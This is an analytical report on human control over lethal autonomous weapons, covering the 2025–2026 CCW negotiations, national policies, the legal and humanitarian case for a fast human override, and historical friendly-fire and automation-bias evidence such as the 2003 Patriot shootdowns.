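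The two camps are closer than their speeches suggest, since the ICRC also denies that it is asking for a new standard of control. They disagree about a weapon that would produce lawful results with very little human involvement. If control is only a means, an air force could give up most of it once tests showed that its drones told airliners from bombers well enough. If the law requires people to make the judgements, good test results would not be enough. Israel's position is more plausible for distinction than for proportionality. Software can correctly identify whether an aircraft is civilian, and a tester can check the result, but the tester has no correct answer to check against when the question is whether the deaths of ten bystanders would be excessive.

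### The Geneva text between December 2025 and September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW since 2017. From 2024 to 2026, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, it worked on "elements of an instrument", a non-binding text that could form the basis of a treaty. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), set out wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. Much of the text changed between that draft and the final report, which the group adopted on 5 September 2026 and which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

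| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The group made capability the explicit test |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Targets | Military objects only | The July draft dropped the restriction |
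| Area and duration | Limits on both | China and Israel sought to delete or loosen them |
| Number of engagements | A limit | The chair's proposal in the final week left it out |
| Deactivation | In a timely manner, or by automatic self-destruction or shutdown | The US and China proposed looser wording |
| Automation bias | Measures to prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" | The draft of 3 September kept safeguards on bias |
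| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | The final report omits it |

The definition survived most intact. A United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the report was adopted, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. This matters for loyal wingmen, because a manufacturer could otherwise avoid the definition by describing a missile-carrying drone as a scout.

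In den Bosch also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. The people planning an attack choose a specific group if they pick out a particular enemy formation themselves. If they give the weapon a category and it selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. A drone that can attack any bomber in a given block of airspace would therefore seem to meet the definition, unlike one that can attack only the four aircraft its pilot has marked. The US Air Force's promise that its drones will fire "within pilot-defined parameters" covers both arrangements.

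### Who does the controlling

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" did not specify when people had to exercise it. In 2025, the chair asked delegations whether people always had to do so while a weapon selected and engaged its target, or could sometimes act more indirectly, before the weapon began to select (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By the final session, the draft had adopted the second option and clarified that control need not be constant or direct.

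The chair then proposed reversing the words, to "control and human judgement", and delegations spent much of an afternoon on the change. Israel supported it because the old phrase might suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain supported it because human mechanisms are only one kind of control that armed forces use. Pakistan objected that in the new phrase "human" describes only the judgement, so a reader could infer that a machine may control itself. Its delegate added that people carry out every measure in the text, since they set the area, limit the time and keep the ability to switch the weapon off.

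Norway, Sri Lanka and China also preferred the old order. Belgium pointed out that even the old wording was a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The new order prevailed, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch used it when he presented the adopted report the following week.

Pakistan's worry seems exaggerated, since the surrounding paragraphs assign responsibility to people. But the new wording would make it easier for a government to count an onboard safety program as "control".

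### What the final report lost

During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft text as it stood or in a stronger form. Afterwards, Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, naming Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It lists four losses:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
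- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the wider scope of the text, which had covered all international law and now covers only IHL.

The loss of predictability and the related terms probably matters most. They were not in the December draft, but the group had added them by July, and the ICRC thought they gave practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A commander can hardly foresee and limit the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Some delegations had objected that IHL contains no agreed definition of these terms. In den Bosch says the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. That requirement preserves part of the idea but leaves testers much less to measure.

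The narrowing of the law may be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. In den Bosch describes the adopted standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles a formula the United States had proposed. Norway, which wanted broader wording, understood that formula to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer, according to the transcript of 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language. Replacing it with "should" would have made existing duties look optional. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

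Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Still, the text affirms that people have a necessary role in complying with the law, and every party to the CCW that took part let it pass, including those that wanted no new rules.

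### Limits on the weapon

A person who won't be watching an attack can still control it by limiting what the weapon may do. The December draft therefore called for states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

The ICRC wants the strictest limits on targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may stop being targets at any time. For example, a weapon launched at noon against a bus that carried soldiers that morning would not detect that the bus was now carrying schoolchildren. Earlier drafts had included a restriction to military objectives by nature.

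The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are *hors de combat* because they are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban and also wants to ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

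Neither of the ICRC's proposals would prohibit the loyal wingmen. A bomber is as clearly military as a tank, even with a crew aboard, so the drones could still hunt bombers. Protection for the passengers on a misidentified airliner would have to come from the other limits, especially those on where and for how long the drones may operate.

China's delegation wanted the list of limits to keep its reference to types of targets but drop those to scale, duration and area, which it found too confining. It argued that an attack should be judged by whether it meets the principles of IHL. Israel wanted to turn the list into examples that states could use where appropriate. The ICRC, which spoke before both of them, had warned against diluting the list or treating it as optional. It considered the list a minimum already, because the list left the maximum area and number of hours to depend on the circumstances.

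Norway wanted a weapon to need fresh authorisation after a certain number of engagements, to keep its actions in line with its commander's intent. For a pilot with five drones, such a rule could prevent one software error from destroying several aircraft before anyone noticed. Denmark welcomed the deletion of this limit, while Nigeria, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to restore it.

Delegations also disagreed about changes during a mission. The December draft would have prohibited a weapon from significantly altering its own mission, for example through machine learning, without human intervention. Belgium noticed that the later wording allowed any human to approve a change, so an employee of a drone's manufacturer might do so. It asked the group to require approval from a human who was operating the system.

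### Must somebody be able to stop the attack?

The December draft encouraged human override but did not require it. It asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a missile that blows itself up after an hour would qualify even if nobody could deactivate it.

In the final week, Ireland proposed a stronger requirement that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The software aboard an autonomous weapon might be able to abort later than a person could.

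Norway defended the principle behind Ireland's proposal by reading it more narrowly. If the law requires a new judgement during an attack, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. On this reading, nobody has to supervise the weapon constantly, but an air force that knows airliners may enter the area needs some way to respond when one does.

Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the law required only care, a commander who prepared an attack with great care would comply even when sending a weapon that nobody can restrain.

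The United States rejected the word "timely" because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. It proposed instead that states neutralise or deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose, a formula taken from the CCW's protocol on mines. This rule alone would not protect the airliner, because the drones would still be serving their purpose. But the United States also suggested measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", again to the extent feasible. China wanted developers to build in suitable means of deactivation or self-destruction "as needed".

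Human Rights Watch does not count timely deactivation or the limit on engagements among the losses in the adopted report. In den Bosch's summary refers only to "relevant measures" of control, which could mean either the December safeguards or the weaker alternatives.

Under IHL, the duty to stop an attack depends on what is "feasible", meaning what people can actually do. A pilot with four seconds and only a label to go on may have no feasible way to save the airliner. But if another pilot could reliably recognise the mistake and cancel in two seconds, the air force would find it harder to argue that nothing more was feasible. Operators' legal duties may therefore become more demanding as their abilities improve.

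### The votes of October and November 2026

The ICRC says that 163 states voted in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but creates no obligations. Support had also grown within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September, more than half of the membership.

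The CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November, after a night of talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Russia also drew out the proceedings, according to The Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

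Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

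The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of a possible instrument. But the states that objected to binding rules in November can object again in 2028.

### National policies

For now, an operator's role depends mostly on their own government's policy. The American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not to unarmed drones, cyber operations or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

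"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the time of firing than a munition circling over a city. The Lieber Institute article takes the directive to mean that, in practice, people must be able to understand and override a weapon. As a general claim, this overstates what the directive requires, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can engage targets without further human intervention. The article also warns that the standard may become a formality without stronger safeguards.

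In May 2026, the Lieber Institute still described the 2023 directive as the basis of American policy. If anything, the government's negotiating position had hardened. In March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Pentagon has also resisted the AI company Anthropic's attempts to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, insisting on access for any lawful use.

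Britain's commitment is somewhat firmer, though its language is similar. Since 2022, its Ministry of Defence has opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. "Involvement" can include design and testing, so the policy does not promise that a person will approve each attack. In the 2026 talks, British delegates said that people give effect to their legal judgements through "measures of control", which could apply to the weapon, its users or the place where they use it. Britain welcomed the September report and wanted further work to stay within the CCW, but did not join Austria's call that month for a mandate to negotiate.

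Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with IHL but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

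China's delegates called human control a core element and argued that it includes judgement, a stronger position than the American one, but they also asked for looser limits on area, duration and deactivation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that China keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

The United States and China also discussed the matter when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even if both leaders meant what was reported,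 the promise might mean very little for an individual attack, because a general who approves a campaign is "involved" in it.

### The operator's own condition

Under the December draft, states should provide operators with understandable interfaces, clear instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and should take measures against automation bias. But the draft does not address the operator's physical or mental condition. It sets no standard for fatigue, stress or workload, and neither requires nor forbids drugs, implants or any other augmentation. The ICRC's proposed additions concern targets, and neither Human Rights Watch nor In den Bosch describes any provision in the final report on the operator's condition.

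Singapore's delegation came closest to discussing operator augmentation when it doubted that a person defending against an air attack could think fast enough to intervene. It treated this limit as fixed, and therefore as a reason not to require human intervention.

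## What is the humanitarian case for a fast human override?

Singapore treated people's slowness as a reason not to require intervention, but it can also be a reason to make intervention faster. If slow intervention costs civilian lives, faster intervention could save some of them. The argument has four steps:

1. Autonomous weapons sometimes misidentify their targets, and civilians sometimes arrive after a sound attack has begun.
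2. Some of these problems become visible only seconds before the weapon does harm.
3. A person who notices in time can stop the attack.
4. A person who notices, decides and acts faster will therefore stop some attacks that a slower person would not, and fewer civilians will die.

Enemark applies a version of this argument to loyal wingmen. He argues that meaningful control depends partly on time, because an operator must be able to override the software before its mistake does harm. He therefore counts a nearby pilot's short radio link as a moral advantage over a satellite link. A BCI might gain a little more time, because the brain typically reacts faster than the body. Enemark accepts that this benefit could be real, but he opposes BCIs for other reasons.

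People have stopped attacks at a very late stage. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in April 1999, a pilot launched a weapon at a radar site and then noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon away, and it exploded in some woods. He could do this only because he could still see the target area and guide the weapon after launch.

### The duty to call off an attack

The pilot's decision was humane, and in many cases the law would require it. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must break off or pause an attack once it becomes "apparent" that the target is civilian, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty binds the crew who carry out an attack as well as the officers who planned it, so aircrew who see a red cross on the roof of a supposed command post can't simply rely on their orders.

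An override may only need to suspend an attack while somebody checks the target. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a Yugoslav convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They paused for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. They called off the attacks after hearing that the convoy included civilian vehicles, but the pause had come too late for anyone already hit.

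The word "apparent" is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a problem has to become apparent to somebody. Suppose a drone's receiver picks up an airliner's civilian code but no person sees it. An air force might then argue that nothing became apparent, and accepting that argument would reward it for not looking. The argument fails under the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which holds that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. It also holds that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own, and calls for weapons designed so that a user can monitor and deactivate them in time.

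The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse either. If an autonomous weapon would act too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use a slower weapon that allows intervention, where feasible. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons when only one can be deactivated quickly.

Some lawyers think the law requires less. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that no current rule requires human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. Even if that is right, a state that lawfully lets software choose a target could still have to stop the attack once an officer sees that the target is an airliner. McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* proposes a modest test that fits both positions, under which people must be able to intervene enough to meet the legal duties they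 would normally have in that operation.

None of this obliges a state to develop faster operators. On a common reading of Article 57, states need not buy the most precise weapons, but they must use the precise weapons they own where that is practicable and would spare civilians. By analogy, an air force would not have to develop a faster override, but if it already had one, leaving it unused would be harder to defend.

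### A time budget

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether a person can override a weapon in time depends on how long each step takes and how much time is available. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and are for a case in which a supervisor's drone has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

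| Step | Nearby pilot | Supervisor on a satellite link | Nearby pilot who can see the civilian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display delay | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Perception: noticing that something is wrong | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Diagnosis: working out what it is | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Decision to stop the attack | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Hand movement | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Link: sending the command | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
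| Weapon response | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **6.0 s** | **8.0 s** | **4.0 s** |

The window is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the last moment at which an abort can still take effect. An override works only if the total in the table is no longer than the window.

Suppose a missile needs 12 seconds to reach its target and can turn away until one second before impact. If a bus comes into view four seconds after launch, an operator has seven seconds to divert the missile. The nearby pilot does so with a second to spare, but the supervisor on the satellite link is a second late. Enemark describes the satellite delay as "only a few seconds", and the two seconds assumed in the table are enough to decide whether the passengers live in this case. If the bus appears seven seconds after launch, the operators have only four seconds and both fail.

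Diagnosis and decision take three quarters of the nearby pilot's six seconds. The hand movement takes 0.3 seconds, so a BCI that replaced the button would save very little time unless it also shortened the thinking. Putting the airliner's civilian code on the display might achieve more. If it cut diagnosis from three seconds to one, the pilot would need four seconds in total, which just fits the four-second window.

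The benefit of responding a second faster depends on how long the windows for overriding an error usually are. If they were spread evenly between zero and 20 seconds, an operator who needed six seconds could be in time for at most 70% of errors, and one who needed five seconds for at most 75%. If nearly all windows lasted several minutes, or less than one second, responding a second faster would save hardly any additional people.

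Some weapons cannot be overridden after launch. In July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The drones had no antennas for contacting an operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, one drone's software selected its target, most likely some propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three civilians.

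Nobody could have overridden that drone, but it isn't clear that an override would have helped. The software seems to have picked the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack, and the miss may not have been visible until the very end. To prevent the deaths, a supervisor would probably have had to object to attacking a petrol station next to people's homes, and the men who launched the drones evidently didn't object.

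A more common arrangement in that war also removes the override. An operator picks the target, and software guides the drone through the last seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that in Ukrainian tests in September, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At an assumed 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, which would give an operator time to intervene if the link survived. But jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones this software, so the link is often missing when an operator would need it.

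### The cost of stopping sound attacks

A quick operator who stops the wrong attacks is not much use. Take 1,000 engagements, again with illustrative numbers, in which the machine is wrong 20 times. The operator catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly stops 5% of the sound attacks:

- wrongful attacks prevented: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- lawful attacks halted: 980 × 0.05 = 49

The operator presses the button 65 times, stopping 16 wrongful attacks and 49 lawful ones. Being right only about a quarter of the time doesn't mean the air force should remove the button, because a mistaken stop may only let an enemy aircraft get away, while a missed error may kill everybody aboard an airliner. On these figures, the override does more good than harm if preventing one wrongful attack is worth more than losing about three lawful ones (49 ÷ 16 ≈ 3.1).

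More generally, let *e* be the share of engagements in which the machine is wrong, *c* the share of errors that the operator catches, and *f* the share of sound attacks that the operator stops by mistake. The number of lawful attacks lost for each wrongful one prevented is then:

(1 − *e*) × *f* ÷ (*e* × *c*)

Changing the assumptions can change this figure a great deal:

| Case, per 1,000 engagements | Wrongful attacks prevented | Wrongful attacks that go ahead | Lawful attacks halted | Lawful attacks lost per wrongful one prevented |
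|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 16 | 4 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Hurried operator: catches 90%, wrongly stops 15% | 18 | 2 | 147 | 8.2 |
| Better machine: wrong only twice | 1.6 | 0.4 | 49.9 | 31 |

The hurried operator prevents two more wrongful attacks but halts 98 more lawful ones. An air force that made its pilots faster by making them jumpier could therefore save a few more civilians but severely weaken its military operations. Augmentation would have to increase speed with little or no increase in the rate of mistaken stops.

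### People make mistakes too

An obvious objection to a human override is that the operator is fallible. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009 where his platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours. He named the essay after a human mistake but uses it to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

The two positions are compatible, because a supervisor can be useful without being a better judge than the machine. In the original example, the machine is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, while the operator would be right in only 947 of them. Adding the operator still cuts wrongful attacks from 20 to four, because the weapon fires only when the machine finds a target and the operator does not object.

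This works only if the operator and the machine make different mistakes. A pilot who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has no independent evidence and will repeat most of the software's errors, while one who can see the civilian code or look out of the window has a chance of catching them. Measuring how often real operators do so requires experiments, and the 80% in the example may well be too high.

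### When stopping an attack does harm

Some of the 49 halted attacks may have been protecting somebody. If a ship's gun is about to shoot down an incoming missile and an operator stops it by mistake, the crew may die. If the gun is defending a city, an override made for humane reasons could kill civilians. Even a correct stop can be dangerous, because a missile that turns away from a bus still has to come down somewhere, and there may be no empty land nearby.

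An override also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or perhaps hijack. Once enemies learn what makes operators hesitate, they can imitate it; a bomber might broadcast an airliner's code, for example.

These are good reasons for not using the same override everywhere. A drone hunting for enemy aircraft can often break off and try again, so a mistaken stop delays it by only a minute. A gun defending a ship from a missile can't try again, and few civilians are likely to be near the missile. The case for a fast override is therefore strong for the drone and weak for the gun. Even so, according to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, including such guns, with mines the main exception.

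An override could also do harm indirectly, by making commanders careless. An air force that trusts its pilots to react quickly might send drones closer to an air route than it otherwise would, creating more emergencies for the pilots to handle. Closing the route would protect passengers better than relying on the pilots' reactions, however fast they are.

### Could machines be more humane?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. It feels no fear or anger, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities, and Arkin claims only that robots could do better, not that they would be perfect.

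Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a child who walks into the target building during the last seconds of a weapon's flight. The weapon might abort its own mission or choose a corner of the building where the blast would do less harm. She suggests that machines may come to assess many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more thoroughly than people, and that this would be a reason to consider their use ethically justified.

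The evidence from real wars is less encouraging so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm increased after its introduction. This undermines claims that AI targeting has already made war more humane. It is weaker evidence against Arkin, because the American programme, Project Maven, helped people to find targets and did not attack by itself. Civilian harm can also rise for other reasons, such as more strikes.

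Better machines would weaken the humanitarian case for the override. With only two errors in 1,000 engagements, the operator in the table halts 31 lawful attacks for each wrongful one. If errors became rare enough, the override would do more harm than good, at least for weapons whose targets might kill civilians if they escaped.

But an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in war. The ICRC points out that hacking, deception and enemy countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in combat than in peacetime. Drones that run the same software can also make the same errors. If one of five drones mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the other four may do the same. A pilot who spots the first mistake can stop all five from attacking, which may prevent several mistaken attacks rather than one.

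Automatic aborts are a harder challenge to the case for a *human* override. A machine needs no hand movement and could finish the diagnosis in a fraction of a second. The Harpy already has a simple version, breaking off its attack if the radar it is chasing stops transmitting. In the shortest windows, a program that checks for civilian codes will react sooner than even a very fast pilot. That leaves the pilot with the cases that no programmer foresaw, which tend to need the most diagnosis and so are the hardest for a person to handle quickly.

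In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the machines follow the laws of war better than people do. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, that shows why someone might hold this view. A young Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, though the law might have allowed it and a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have done so. An override could leave room for such mercy, which no improvement in target recognition would supply. But the soldiers had time to think, so the story is a better argument for having a person present than for making that person fast.

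### A veto is not a decision to kill

Someone who can only stop attacks can spare people, but a different person or a machine still starts the killing. A fast veto therefore meets the dignity objection no better than a slow one. The humanitarian argument is about how many civilians survive, so it does not address that objection. An air force that installed a fast override could fairly say that it had made its drones safer, but not that a person had chosen each target.

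The difference also affects how much evidence the operator needs. A pilot should be reasonably certain that the aircraft is a bomber before ordering an attack, but a serious doubt may be enough to stop one, since a mistaken stop usually loses a military opportunity and a mistaken order kills people. The pilot then needs to establish only that the aircraft might be an airliner, so diagnosis might take one second instead of three. There would be more mistaken stops, as with the hurried operator. An air force could reasonably accept them over a busy air route, but it would have less reason to do so if the suspected bomber were heading for a city, where hesitation could also kill civilians.

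## How well do unaugmented operators catch a machine's mistakes?

The operator who catches 80% of a machine's errors is hypothetical. Since the 1980s, though, real crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves. Psychologists have also measured how people respond to bad advice from a computer. The results vary widely with what operators can see, how they trained and what else they are doing.

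### Two aircraft in eleven days

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. The system can fire automatically unless the crew stops it, or it can run in a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must authorise each shot.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

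1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. No answer came, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
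4. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

According to the British summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns at a general's request, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even ten seconds is longer than the six seconds the nearby pilot needed in the illustrative time budget.

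This crew did not need to be faster. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

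After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

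CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) notes that the Patriot that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode. Its crew were in the loop and approved the shot. In the second case, a person set off the launch by accident. Both launches followed a human act, but nobody involved knew they were shooting at a friendly aircraft.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortcomings. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software.

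Patriot crews had reason to trust the software. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. A crew that believed the software was therefore right in nine of eleven engagements. In the other two, Patriots shot down coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so these losses amounted to about one in 20,000 flights but 18% of the Patriot's engagements. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots.

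An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If the board was right, though, this was the only moment in either case when a faster operator might have saved a life. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the crew personally responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

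Many of the causes long predated the war. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Operational tests had also shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information was never included in operator training.

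In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the software's development, tracing military accidents, including these, to a disconnect between the contractors who write the software and the people who use it. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The Tornado case supports both arguments. If the software's criteria had been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, it might never have given the crew the false label.

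### Too much trust and too little

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as the Patriot, and it too can fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army has used the Patriot with how the Navy has used Aegis.

| | Army: Patriot in 2003 | Navy: Aegis |
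|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Automatic engagement was the default | Prefers decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a track | Crews relied heavily on the software | Several qualified sailors take part |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may be faulty |
| Best-known failure | Crew believed a wrong label | Crew disregarded correct information |

In 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

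A habit of doubting the machine did not protect these passengers, and the Navy's approach might not have saved the Tornado either. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told sailors with little time and no correct IFF reply to assume the contact was an enemy. The comparison rests on too few accidents to establish which service's approach is safer, but it does show that an air force can't solve the problem just by telling pilots to be sceptical. Pilots need to know when to trust the machine, which is much harder to teach.

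### Following bad advice

Much of the research on automation bias builds on an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges that were always right. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right.

When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. Psychologists call these misses *errors of omission*. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Following such a recommendation is an *error of commission*.

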